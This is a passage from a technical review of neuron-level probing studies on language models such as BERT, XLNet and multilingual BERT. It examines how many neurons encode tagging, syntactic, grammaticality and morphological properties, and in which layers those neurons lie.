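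T-ELMo is the exception, with 716 neurons (10%) for semantic tagging and 430 (6%) for part of speech. Durrani and colleagues suggest that this model may spread knowledge of word meaning over more neurons. At the looser margin, the counts are closer, at 286 and 215. ELMo and XLNet also need more neurons for semantic tagging than for part of speech at the looser margin, but the XLNet figure is questionable. A probe on 400 XLNet neurons scored 90.92% on semantic tags in the looser search and 92.62% in the stricter one, which suggests that one of the two entries is wrong. Even if every figure is correct, semantic tagging needs fewer neurons than chunking in all four models at both margins.

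### Sentence-level tasks

Semantic tagging covers only the meaning class of single words. For the meaning of whole sentences, the available neuron counts come from GLUE, a set of benchmark tasks for language understanding. Dalvi and colleagues applied LCA to seven of these tasks, again keeping 97% of full performance.

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
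| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 392,702 | 30 | 90 |
| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 363,846 | 10 | 20 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 104,743 | 40 | 20 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 67,349 | 30 | 70 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are in meaning | 5,749 | 290 | 300 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,668 | 190 | 170 |
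| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,490 | 320 | 400 |

With ten BERT neurons, the probe scored 90.8% at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, compared with 91.2% with all 9,984. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the task requires far fewer neurons than telling nouns from verbs.

But these counts are poor evidence about how a pretrained model represents meaning, because Dalvi and colleagues first fine-tuned each model, training it further on the task in question. They then used the vector of a special marker that stands for the whole text. Fine-tuning trains the model to put the answer into that vector in a form that a simple classifier can read. For the tagging tasks, they used the pretrained models unchanged. The sentence-level tasks also have only two or three labels, or a single rating in the case of STS-B. Dalvi and colleagues similarly argue that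 the counts are low because fine-tuning lets the model condense a sentence into a few features, whereas word-level tasks require it to keep information about every word.

Tasks with more training data also tend to need fewer neurons. The four tasks with more than 60,000 examples need at most 90 neurons, while the three with fewer than 6,000 need at least 170. More fine-tuning may concentrate the answer in fewer neurons, or a probe with little training data may rank neurons badly and so need more of them. The count for RTE is especially uncertain because Dalvi and colleagues tested on only 277 sentence pairs, so one percentage point of accuracy is fewer than three pairs. These results don't support the idea that sentence meaning needs many neurons, but the low counts don't refute it for a model without fine-tuning.

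### Could the counting method produce the syntactic gap?

The step size doesn't explain the gap between chunking and part of speech. With steps of about 100 neurons, even in the least favourable case, chunking would need just over 900 neurons and part of speech 400, a ratio of about 2.25. The steps do hide smaller differences. BERT and XLNet have identical counts on all four tasks at the 0.5-point margin, and every figure from 2023 is a multiple of 5%. Both patterns suggest a coarse grid rather than a coincidence.

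The margin could matter more, because half a point is a larger share of the errors on some tasks than on others. The full BERT probe gets about 4% of part-of-speech tags wrong, so half a point is an eighth of its errors. On CCG it gets nearly 8% wrong, so half a point is only a sixteenth of its errors, which makes the margin stricter. But its error rate on semantic tags is also nearly 8%, and semantic tagging needs no more neurons than part-of-speech tagging. Chunking, with an error rate of 5%, has nearly the same relative margin as part-of-speech tagging but needs 2.5 times as many neurons. With a 2-point margin it needs 2.4 times as many, so the gap between these two tasks barely depends on the margin.

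For CCG in BERT, however, the two margins give inconsistent results. In the looser search, a probe on 698 neurons scored 91.73% on the test set, 0.43 points below the full probe's 92.16% and so within the stricter margin of 0.5 points. Unless this set did worse on the data that Durrani and colleagues used to choose it, the stricter search should have stopped at about 700 neurons instead of 1,500. CCG would then need 1.75 times as many neurons as part of speech instead of 3.75 times. It would also need fewer than chunking, for which a probe on 600 neurons was still 1.48 points short. The XLNet count doesn't have this problem, since a CCG probe on 734 neurons scored 1.44 points below the full probe.

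The number of labels doesn't fully explain why some tasks need more neurons than others. LCA builds its ranking from the top neurons of every label, so a task with more labels may need more neurons. But chunking needs more neurons than part-of-speech tagging, even though it has half as many labels (22 versus 44). Semantic tagging has 73 labels and needs about as many neurons as part-of-speech tagging. In multilingual experiments in 2023, Durrani and colleagues found that 5% of neurons were enough for both a French tag set of 13 labels and a German one of 52. However, they seem to have reused this percentage from English, so the true minimum could differ between the two languages.

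CCG is more vulnerable to this problem because it has 1,272 labels. At its first step, LCA takes at least one neuron for each label. If every label had a different top neuron, 1,272 neurons would enter the ranking together in no meaningful order, many of them for categories that hardly ever occur. Useful neurons could then end up far down the list, which would inflate the neuron count.

When only the top-ranked 20% of BERT's neurons were left in the probe's input, accuracy on CCG was 75.13%, four points higher than with a random 20%. For parts of speech, the difference was over 60 points. Durrani and colleagues interpreted the small difference on CCG as a sign that information about complex tasks is distributed redundantly across the network. A CCG ranking that barely separates useful neurons from the rest would also produce a small difference.

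The 2020 study also used different settings for different tasks. CCG had a much weaker L1 penalty than part of speech, and the chunking probe had 8,881 training sentences while the other tasks had over 36,000. Dalvi and colleagues removed both differences by using the same penalties and about 150,000 training words for every task. Chunking still needed more than twice as many neurons as part of speech in both BERT and XLNet. The count for CCG fell to 330 in BERT, the same as for semantic tagging, but was 690 in XLNet.

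Part of that disagreement between the models comes from unequal accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues allowed a 3% loss, but the neuron sets they report all lose less than that, and by different amounts. On CCG, BERT's 330 neurons score 1.2 points below the full probe, while XLNet's 690 score 0.4 points below. BERT's 750 neurons for chunking come within 0.6 points of the full probe, so chunking would probably need somewhat fewer if it were allowed the same loss as CCG.

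Near-duplicate neurons may account for much of the remaining difference. In a further experiment, Dalvi and colleagues dropped the upper layers that a task did not need, grouped neurons whose activity was strongly correlated, and kept one neuron from each group. They then ranked the neurons that were left. After this, CCG needed 400 neurons in BERT and 300 in XLNet, no more than semantic tagging, which needed 400 in both. Chunking needed 600 in both, still the most of any task.

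The ranking was hardly necessary for CCG. A probe on 429 BERT neurons, one picked at random from each broad group of correlated neurons, scored 89.9%, compared with 89.8% for all 9,984. A similar selection of 357 neurons lowered chunking accuracy by 3.5 points. The smaller set explains some of that loss, but semantic tagging lost only 0.2 points with 378 neurons.

Chunking is therefore better evidence than CCG supertagging that syntax needs more neurons. This fits poorly with the view that neuron counts simply grow with task complexity, since CCG supertagging is much harder.

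### How much the rest of the sentence matters

Durrani and colleagues attribute the higher neuron counts for syntax to relations between nonadjacent words. If they are right, tasks that depend more on context should need more neurons. The layer-by-layer results of Dalvi and colleagues offer a way to check this. BERT's starting vectors contain nothing about the surrounding words, so the difference in accuracy between a probe on these vectors and a probe on all layers roughly measures how much a task depends on context. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent.

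| Task | Labels | Starting vectors | All layers | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 5.6 |
| Semantic tagging | 73 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 10.5 |
| Chunking | 22 | 77.5 | 94.6 | 17.1 |
| CCG supertagging | 1,272 | 70.0 | 90.1 | 20.1 |

The two syntactic tasks, chunking and CCG, gain the most from context. In XLNet, where the gains are similar, the neuron counts at 97% follow the same order: 280 for part of speech, 290 for semantic tagging, 660 for chunking and 690 for CCG. So context probably explains some of the gap, but the relation is loose. Semantic tagging gains nearly twice as much from context as part of speech but needs hardly any more neurons, and CCG gains more than chunking but may need fewer neurons in BERT.

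Chunking may need so many neurons because its labels cut across word classes. In *the city*, the noun *city* is inside a noun phrase, but in *city officials complained* it begins one. The probe has to combine information about the word with information about whether a phrase has already started. A CCG category is more closely tied to the word. A determiner, for example, usually takes a noun to its right, wherever it occurs. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require a chunking task with separate labels for phrase type and position within the phrase.

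### Relations between two words

Dependency labelling needs 15% of neurons, apparently the same share as CCG, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The dependency probe of Durrani and colleagues used the joined vectors of both words, so it had 19,968 inputs instead of 9,984. Each neuron appears twice in this joined list, once for each word, and can take up two places in the ranking. If the 15% refers to the joined list, it amounts to about 3,000 inputs. Probes that used only one of the two words, or the average of both vectors, were less accurate. The size of the label set does not explain the high count, because the English task has 49 labels, about as many as part of speech.

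The ranking behind this figure is also open to doubt. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) found that LCA worked badly on joined vectors. The paper studied constituency, the grouping of words into nested phrases. Its probe took two words and had to pick, from 28 options, the type of the smallest phrase containing both. In a sentence about a luxury car maker, for example, the answer for *luxury* and *maker* is a noun phrase.

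Arps and colleagues' probe on RoBERTa was right 84.4% of the time with all neurons. But when they trained it on only some of the neurons, a random selection sometimes did better than the same number of top-ranked ones. They suggest this is because the ranking mixes inputs from both words. For dependency labels in English BERT, Durrani and colleagues found that the top-ranked 15% of neurons beat a random 15% by only 0.3 points. When a ranking is this close to random, a count based on it is weak evidence of how few neurons would be enough.

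Arps and colleagues also tested two versions of chunking that need only one word's vector. In the simple version, the probe labels each word as the beginning, inside or end of a phrase, or as a phrase of its own. The detailed version adds the type of phrase. With all neurons, RoBERTa reached 95.9% on the simple version and 90.7% on the detailed one. Probes using 20–30% of the neurons matched the full accuracy.

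This 20–30% amounts to 2,000 to 3,000 neurons, two to three times as many as Durrani and colleagues report for chunking. The simple version has only four labels, which is further evidence that the number of labels isn't the main explanation. But the higher figure doesn't show that constituency is more spread out than other syntactic properties. Arps and colleagues required a probe on some of the neurons to match the full probe, which is stricter than requiring it to come within half a point or a point. They also took their labels from complete trees instead of a flat division into phrases. And they found little difference between top-ranked, random and even bottom-ranked neurons at any given size. So 20–30% is roughly how many neurons are needed for almost any selection to work, and a better search could well find a much smaller set.

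Such counts may not reflect syntax alone, because words that go together in meaning often belong to the same phrase, so a probe can use meaning to predict structure. To test this, Arps and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others from similar grammatical contexts. For instance, a man who was "61 years old" became "5,400 years old". A probe trained and tested on the text with two thirds of the words replaced still reached 90.2% on simple chunking, down from 95.9%, so most of the information does not depend on the text making sense.

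The neuron rankings changed much more than the accuracy. Of the top tenth of neurons for the original text, only 21% were also in the top tenth for the text with two thirds replaced, compared with 10% expected by chance. Arps and colleagues conclude that different neurons capture syntactic and semantic information. But random neurons did nearly as well as top-ranked ones, so the rankings might also have differed because many sets of neurons were equally good. We can't tell from the change in ranking how many of the neurons counted for chunking on ordinary text capture syntax.

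### Why can ten neurons detect an ungrammatical sentence?

Grammaticality is also a syntactic property, yet Wang and colleagues' probes detected it well from about ten selected neurons and to some extent even from ten random ones. Their study covers six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They derived the training text from 50,000 newspaper and book sentences, and the probes read only the vector of the last token, usually a full stop.

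Wang and colleagues selected neurons by strengthening an L1 penalty until only a chosen share of the weights were nonzero. They then trained a new probe with an L2 penalty on the remaining neurons. The smallest share, 0.01%, is about 4 of the 32,768 neurons in the smallest Llama model and about 16 of the 150,528 in the larger Gemma model.

They tested these probes on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as *The cats licked themselves* and *The cats licked itself*. A probe using all the neurons of the best layer scored the grammatical sentence higher in 80 to 88% of pairs, depending on the model.

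The signal seems to be mostly about grammar. On pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award or winning a battle, the whole-layer probe did worse than comparing the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. The probe was right in 90 to 99% of pairs testing agreement between determiners and nouns, as in *these cat*, but in only 70 to 84% of pairs testing quantifiers. It is therefore better described as detecting many common kinds of error than as a complete test of grammaticality.

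Several differences from the tagging studies could explain why this judgement needs so few neurons, including the standard of success. Durrani and colleagues required nearly full accuracy, and the last few points of accuracy take many more neurons. Wang and colleagues fixed the size of the set in advance and measured how well it performed. Ten neurons that perform well are not necessarily a minimal set as the tagging studies define it.

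The judgement is also binary, so a probe needs only one score per sentence, and a few neurons whose activations rise or fall with that score are enough. A part-of-speech probe must separate 44 labels with the same set of neurons. The low counts for fine-tuned models on sentence-level tasks fit this explanation, and Wang and colleagues' result shows that small sets can also work without fine-tuning. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the four-label chunking task would then have needed far fewer neurons than Arps and colleagues found, even allowing for their stricter standard.

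The token position at which the probe reads its vector probably matters too. By the last token, the model has been able to gather evidence from the whole sentence, and it may already have summarized any sign of an error there. For chunking and CCG supertagging, the probe must instead identify each word's role at that word's own position. Ten neurons at the full stop can hold the result of a process that involved thousands of others earlier in the sentence, so a probe could need few neurons to detect grammaticality even if it needs many to recover the structure that makes a sentence grammatical.

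Finally, Wang and colleagues' larger Gemma model has 15 times as many neurons as BERT-base, which improves the chance of finding a few very informative ones. They also selected neurons with an L1 penalty, which tends to keep only one of several near-duplicates, while LCA can rank many of them near the top. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would have to run the same selection method, with the same margin, on grammaticality, parts of speech and chunking in a single model.

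## Which word classes and grammatical features need the fewest neurons?

Durrani and colleagues reported in 2023 that determiners and numbers need as few as ten neurons in BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, while nouns and verbs need many more. Grammatical features such as tense, gender and case need an average of about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT, though two neurons are enough to tell most English past-tense verbs from present-tense ones.

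### Labels within a task

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues had already found such contrasts within part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging and chunking, in ELMo and T-ELMo as well as BERT and XLNet. The table combines the labels they name in the two studies.

| Task | Labels with few neurons | Labels with many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | determiners, numbers, interjections, the word *to* | nouns, verbs, plural proper nouns |
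| Semantic tagging | months, comparisons of equality (*as tall as you*) | locations, organisations |
| Chunking | later words of a particle phrase | first word of a verb phrase |

Durrani and colleagues published most of these counts only as bar charts. The scales of the 2023 charts go up to 80 neurons for parts of speech, 150 for semantic tags and 300 for chunking.

A label's count shows only how the full probe spreads its weight over the neurons. A count of ten for determiners doesn't mean ten neurons would be enough to find the determiners in a text.

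The counts also depend on the task, because all the labels of a task share one minimal neuron set. Part-of-speech tagging has 44 labels and a set of about 500 neurons, while chunking has 22 labels and a set of about 1,000. If no neuron were assigned to two labels, the average would be 11 neurons per part of speech and 45 per chunk label. A chunk label can therefore have a higher count than a part of speech just because its task has fewer labels and a larger set, a problem that doesn't affect comparisons within a task.

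### Why do some labels need so few?

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues described the labels with few neurons as covering functional or unambiguous words that a model can handle without context. In 2023, they argued that open classes such as nouns need more neurons because they occur in a greater variety of contexts.

The first explanation fits determiners poorly. *The* can come before almost any noun, in almost any part of a sentence, so its contexts are at least as varied as those of a typical noun. The two classes clearly differ in size. English has a few dozen determiners and many thousands of nouns, and a probe can find most determiners by recognising a few very common words.

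The low counts might therefore reflect a memorised word list. The clearest case is *to*. The part-of-speech labels come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with hand-checked labels. It gives *to* its own label, whether the word is a preposition or comes before an infinitive, so predicting this label is the same as recognising one word. Months are nearly as simple, with twelve names and their abbreviations.

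The selectivity results do not rule this out. Durrani and colleagues calculated selectivity for whole tasks rather than single labels, and their probe on the top 5% of BERT's neurons still got about 64% of the random labels right. Frequent function words are the easiest to memorise, so they probably account for much of that score.

Memorising can't explain why numbers need few neurons, however, because there are infinitely many numbers. The words that most activate one of RoBERTa's number neurons are *23*, *28*, *7.567*, *56* and *43*, and those for a similar neuron in BERT include *712* and *14.24*. A reader can recognise 7.567 as a number without having seen it before. A class with very many members can thus need few neurons because its members look alike.

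Label frequency is another possible explanation, which neither study tested. Several of the labels with few neurons are very rare. Interjections such as *oh* hardly ever occur in newspaper articles. Particle phrases, like *up* in *gave up*, almost always consist of one word, so the label for later words in the phrase is hardly ever used. The probe's training penalizes weights equally for rare and common labels, but a rare label contributes much less to the prediction error. Missing every interjection, for example, would barely lower the probe's overall accuracy. Training may therefore leave most of a rare label's weights near zero, which makes the label look concentrated.

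Frequency can't be the whole explanation either. Determiners, numbers and *to* are common in newspaper text and need few neurons, while plural proper nouns such as *Americans* are rare and need many. But plural proper nouns, unlike *to*, are also easy to confuse with two other labels, ordinary plural nouns and singular names, so the probe may need extra neurons to tell them apart.

The evidence best fits a looser version of the 2020 explanation, in which a label needs few neurons when a few simple cues identify it. These cues can be particular words or a shared form, such as digits. The counts for interjections and particle phrases are the least trustworthy because they could result from a shortage of examples.

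One could test the word-list explanation by training a probe on some determiners and testing it on others. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) made sure that no dictionary form appeared in both their training and test data, but they were studying which neurons different languages share and did not compare neuron counts for individual word classes. To test the effect of frequency, one could give the probe the same number of examples of each label.

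### English, German and French

The contrast between determiners and nouns also appears in other languages. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues trained probes on multilingual BERT and XLM-R for English, German and French. They converted the labels to a common tag set because the languages' original sets differed in size. The profiles were very similar across the three languages, with determiners and conjunctions taking few neurons and nouns and verbs taking many.

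The results from the three languages are not independent evidence, because Durrani and colleagues used parallel versions of the same news text, labeled by an automatic tagger. The versions probably have similar proportions of nouns, verbs and determiners. If word lists or label frequencies cause the contrast, they would cause it in all three languages.

For dependency relations, such as subject and object, German needed many more neurons than English or French. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to German word order, which is more complex and can separate words that belong together. In *Er ruft seine Mutter an* ("He calls his mother"), for instance, the first syllable of the verb *anrufen* comes at the end of the sentence, so a model must connect *ruft* and *an* across the words between them.

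They also found an especially high count for the German compound relation and attributed it to how easily German forms new compounds. This explanation is less convincing, because German writes most compounds as one word, like *Haustür* ("front door"), and a dependency relation connects two separate words. Universal Dependencies, the scheme behind the labels, treats the link between a verb and its separated particle as a type of compound, so separable verbs may account for this count too.

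Part of the German excess may come from the counting method. The German data have 35 relation labels, compared with 49 for English and 40 for French, but Durrani and colleagues used the top 15% of neurons for all three. When a set of the same size is divided among fewer labels, each label contributes more neurons. If no neuron served two labels, the average German label would have 1.4 times as many neurons as the average English one, even if word order had no effect. It would have only 1.14 times as many as the average French one, so a large gap between German and French would be better evidence for the word-order explanation.

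### Tense, number, gender and case

A part-of-speech label such as "past-tense verb" combines several pieces of information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues separately studied grammatical features such as tense, number, gender, case and person in 36 languages. They used their Gaussian probe, which can evaluate any set of neurons without retraining, to find the most informative neurons in multilingual BERT and fastText. FastText gives each word one vector of 300 numbers, which stays the same in every sentence.

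On average, the information levelled off after about 35 neurons in BERT and about ten dimensions in fastText. The two models are much closer when measured as a share of the whole vector, with 4.6% for BERT and 3.3% for fastText.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured the information with normalised mutual information (NMI), which is the fraction of the uncertainty about a feature that the neurons remove. If $V$ is the feature and $\mathbf{h}_C$ contains the values of the chosen neurons,

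$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{H(V)-H(V\mid \mathbf{h}_C)}{H(V)}$$

Here $H(V)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty in bits before looking at the neurons. $H(V\mid \mathbf{h}_C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, estimated by averaging $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gave to each test word's correct value.

For example, the English test text has 940 present-tense and 981 past-tense words, so the initial uncertainty about tense is almost exactly one bit. A probe that always gave the correct tense a probability of 0.9 would leave 0.15 bits of uncertainty and score 0.85. A probe that always answered 50–50 would score 0. Confident mistakes can push the score far below 0, because giving the correct tense a probability of 0.001 adds a penalty of about ten bits for that word.

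NMI is more informative than accuracy when one value is much more common than the others. On Latin, for example, the probe's accuracy averaged slightly more than 65% across features, but always guessing the most common value would score 65% too. The probe's NMI was close to zero.

With the best two dimensions, fastText averaged an NMI of 0.306 over all languages and features, about twice BERT's average. For a feature with two equally common values, this means the correct value typically gets a probability of about 62% with fastText and 56% with BERT. With 50 dimensions, the NMI gap shrank to 0.053. BERT improved substantially between two and ten neurons and again between ten and 50, while fastText improved little after ten.

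English tense is more concentrated than the average feature. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plotted English verbs by their values on the two BERT neurons most informative about tense, and the past and present forms fell into largely separate clusters. For the average feature, two neurons remove only about 15% of the uncertainty about its value.

The general pattern had exceptions. In Indic languages such as Hindi, BERT carried more information than fastText even with two neurons. With 50 dimensions, fastText was ahead on most features but behind on animacy, gender and number, possibly because these features often depend on other words. For example, an English reader needs the rest of the sentence to know whether *sheep* is singular or plural, but fastText represents each word without its context.

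### Is fastText really more concentrated than BERT?

Differences between fastText and BERT make the comparison uneven. FastText builds a word's vector partly from short sequences of its letters, so an ending such as *-ed* directly affects the vector. BERT may divide the same word into pieces, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the pieces, which mixes the ending with the stem. Durrani and colleagues kept only the last piece, where English endings usually are. FastText also has separate vectors for each language, while multilingual BERT uses the same 768 positions for all of them.

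The figure of 35 applies only to BERT's last layer. A layer closer to the input might hold the same information in fewer neurons.

Their data cannot confirm the contrast between closed and open classes either. They left out every feature value with fewer than 100 different words in the training, validation or test text, which mostly removed function words. For example, they excluded definiteness in Portuguese because only articles mark it.

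### Results with a steadier probe

Stańczak and colleagues compared the Gaussian probe with their latent-variable probe, a linear probe trained on changing subsets of neurons. They tested 29 combinations of language and feature in Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian, again using the last layer of multilingual BERT. The table gives the average NMI for random sets of neurons. The last row covers only six of the 29 combinations.

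| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |
| Linear, trained once on all neurons | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Latent-variable | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Retrained for every set | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The last row is the best guide to what the neurons contain. Ten random neurons remove 10% of the uncertainty. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues removed roughly 15% with two well-chosen neurons, although the languages and features differ. With 250 random neurons, a third of the layer, the probe recovers 86% of what it gets from all 768. Choosing the right neurons matters much more for very small sets than for large ones.

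These results also cast some doubt on the average of 35. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues kept the highest earlier estimate whenever a new one was lower, so the curve goes flat when the probe fails, just as it does when there is no more information to find. When Stańczak and colleagues searched for the best neurons instead of drawing them at random, the Gaussian and latent-variable probes performed about equally well on small sets, but the latent-variable probe did far better on larger ones. BERT's curve may therefore level off later than the Gaussian probe suggests.

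The Gaussian probe does not use the full vector well. In experiments by Stańczak and colleagues, it averaged 87% accuracy with all 768 neurons, compared with 95% for an ordinary linear probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' second reason for thinking that 50 neurons were enough was that the Gaussian probe was almost as accurate with 50 as with the full vector, but matching that probe's full accuracy is easier than meeting LCA's target.

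The number of neurons needed for the same feature also varies between languages. For gender, Stańczak and colleagues found that NMI rose more slowly in Russian and Polish than in Arabic and Portuguese as neurons were added, especially over the first few. They conclude that gender information is more dispersed in Russian and Polish, and attribute the lower scores to these languages having three genders, while Arabic and Portuguese have two. Another possible cause is that Russian and Polish endings often express gender, number and case together, so a neuron that responds to an ending may give only partial information about gender.

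A linear probe recovers most of the information about grammatical features that can be decoded from random sets of 50 neurons. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised the average NMI from 0.21 to 0.26, and adding a second hidden layer raised it only to 0.27.

### Do languages share these neurons?

Some neurons are informative about the same feature in several languages, so a multilingual model does not need a separate set of 35 per feature for each language. In the 2023 article, Stańczak and colleagues compared the 30 most informative neurons for number across their six languages. Arabic, English, Polish, Portuguese and Russian all shared more of these neurons than chance would predict. These five languages use three scripts, so shared spellings cannot easily explain the overlap. The overlap was also significant for gender, and for case it was strongest between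 Russian and Polish.

The larger study, *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, covers 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories in multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. For each language and category, Stańczak and colleagues used the latent-variable probe to select 50 neurons from the last layer. On average, two languages shared about ten of these 50 neurons (20%), while two random selections of 50 from BERT's 768 neurons would share about three.

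The table shows the percentage of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Person | 276 | 8 | 25 | 13 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
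| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Aspect | 153 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Comparison (*big*, *bigger*) | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 |

Number is the best-supported example of languages sharing neurons. Comparison has an even higher percentage in XLM-R base, but that figure is based on only ten language pairs. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that sharing is harder for categories with many values. The results for case fit this explanation, since overlap was lower for languages with more cases, with correlations of about −0.4 in all three models. But the correlations for number and person were weakly positive, which does not fit.

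Closely related languages shared more neurons than unrelated ones. This could mean that the model represents similar grammars in similar ways, but related languages also have many words and word pieces in common. Keeping each language's training and test words separate does not remove this shared vocabulary. The link between neuron overlap and grammatical similarity was strongest for animacy, but nearly all the languages in the sample that mark animacy are Slavic, so the effects of grammar and language family are hard to separate.

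Languages with more pretraining text also tended to share more neurons, but the correlation was usually modest. Across nine features and three models, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.65, and 19 of the 27 values were below 0.35, although Stańczak and colleagues call it very high. The correlation was clearest for definiteness and animacy and close to zero for case.

They also report less overlap in the large version of XLM-R than in the base version. They suggest that a smaller model has less capacity and so has to reuse neurons across languages. Yet the large model had a higher share of significant pairs for number and part of speech. This may be partly because it has 1,024 neurons per layer instead of 768, so the same overlap is less likely to arise by chance.

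The 20% figure probably understates how much the languages have in common. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a search can pick one for Polish and another for Russian, even if either would work for both languages. To measure sharing more directly, researchers could train a probe on the neurons selected for one language and test how well those neurons predict the feature in another.

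## In which layers are the neurons for each property found?

The neurons that a probe selects for suffixes are mainly in the first two layers of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, and those for CCG supertagging are mainly in the last few. Among the other properties, neurons for word-level properties tend to be in earlier layers than neurons for syntax, with dependency labelling as the main exception. But these positions show only where the selected neurons are when the probe can use every layer. A probe can often do nearly as well without the layers that supply most of its neurons.

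### One probe per layer, or one for all layers

Before neuron-level studies, researchers usually located a property by training a separate probe on each layer and comparing accuracies. Liu, Gardner and colleagues did this in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), using linear probes for six models and 17 tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking and CCG supertagging. In the transformers, the best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle. A weighted average of all layers beat the best single layer on most tasks, which suggests the layers contain partly different information.

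A probe on one layer measures how much of a property a linear classifier can read there, but not where the model computed it. Each block adds to the vector it receives and passes most of the old information on, so many layers score about the same. Dalvi and colleagues found that, depending on the tagging task, up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers came within 1% of a probe on all layers together, so it means little which of those layers scores best.

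Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, instead measured what each layer adds. They trained a probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and each probe learned its own weighted average of the layers it had. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" of a task is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

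Suppose a task scores 80 with the starting vectors, 88 with layer 1 added, and 90 with layer 2 added, and later layers don't raise the score. Its expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2.

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software performed these steps in the same order. Tenney and colleagues also looked at how much weight a probe with access to every layer gave to each one. The weights put the tasks in the same order, but for many tasks they were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, while the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7. Their explanation is that simple cues settle many examples early, while difficult examples need later layers.

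They also found that syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was generally spread across the whole network. A property can be readable in every layer and still need only a few neurons in each, so this result doesn't show that semantic properties need many neurons, though it may have encouraged that belief.

Durrani and colleagues train one probe on all layers together and count how many of its top-ranked neurons come from each layer. They argued in 2020 that this compares the layers fairly and shows the differences between them more clearly. In T-ELMo, for example, Liu and colleagues had found layer 1 best for parts of speech, with layers 2 and 3 almost as accurate. Most of the joint probe's top neurons came from layer 1. That difference is clearer, but if the three layers contain nearly the same information, a slight advantage for layer 1 could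 be enough to put most of the top neurons there.

### The rise from suffixes to CCG categories

Part-of-speech neurons, like suffix neurons, come mainly from the lower layers, although in BERT most layers contribute some. Layers 4 to 7 contribute the most semantic tagging neurons in BERT. BERT's chunking neurons come more from the middle and higher layers, and its CCG supertagging neurons come more from the final layers. In XLNet and RoBERTa, the last layer contributes more CCG supertagging neurons than any other.

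In BERT, the numbers of CCG and part-of-speech neurons vary only moderately across layers. BERT has about 1,500 CCG neurons, so an even spread would put about 115 in each layer. The scale on the chart Durrani and colleagues published in 2023 ends at 175, so the layer with the most CCG neurons has at most about one and a half times its even share. For parts of speech, an even spread would put 38 neurons in each layer and the scale ends at 80, so the layer with the most has at most about twice its even share.

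Durrani and colleagues suggest that neurons for suffixes and parts of speech are in the lower layers because the first layers put split words back together. This can't explain the neurons in layer 0, because no block has run yet at that point. Layer 0 contributes to these tasks in BERT, though hardly at all in XLNet. A simpler explanation for its neurons is that common words have their own starting vectors, and for split words the probe reads the last piece, which is often the ending. Putting split words back together could still explain the neurons in layer 1. Counting neurons separately for split and unsplit words could test this.

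### Dependency labels and other exceptions

Durrani and colleagues found the neurons for dependency labelling mostly in layers 4 and 5, in English, German and French, and in both multilingual and monolingual models. If neurons simply moved up with task complexity, these would be near the top, because dependency labelling is a syntactic task and apparently needs as large a share of the neurons as CCG supertagging.

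They don't explain the exception, but the probe's input may be responsible. The dependency probe receives the vectors of both words, so it can combine information that the model has not yet combined. Given the vectors of *the* and *city*, it can predict "determiner" from little more than their parts of speech. A CCG probe receives only one word's vector, which must already contain information about the surrounding phrases, and attention takes several blocks to collect that information. Durrani and colleagues did not report which layers their less accurate one-word dependency probes used.

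The distance between words probably matters too. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the expected-layer measurement on BERT-base and sorted the test examples by the length of text involved. Dependencies had a higher expected layer when longer examples were included. They had a lower expected layer than named entities, such as people and places, of the same length. But the order reversed when all the dependencies spanned at least nine words and all the entities three to five. By varying the mix of lengths for seven tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the tasks.

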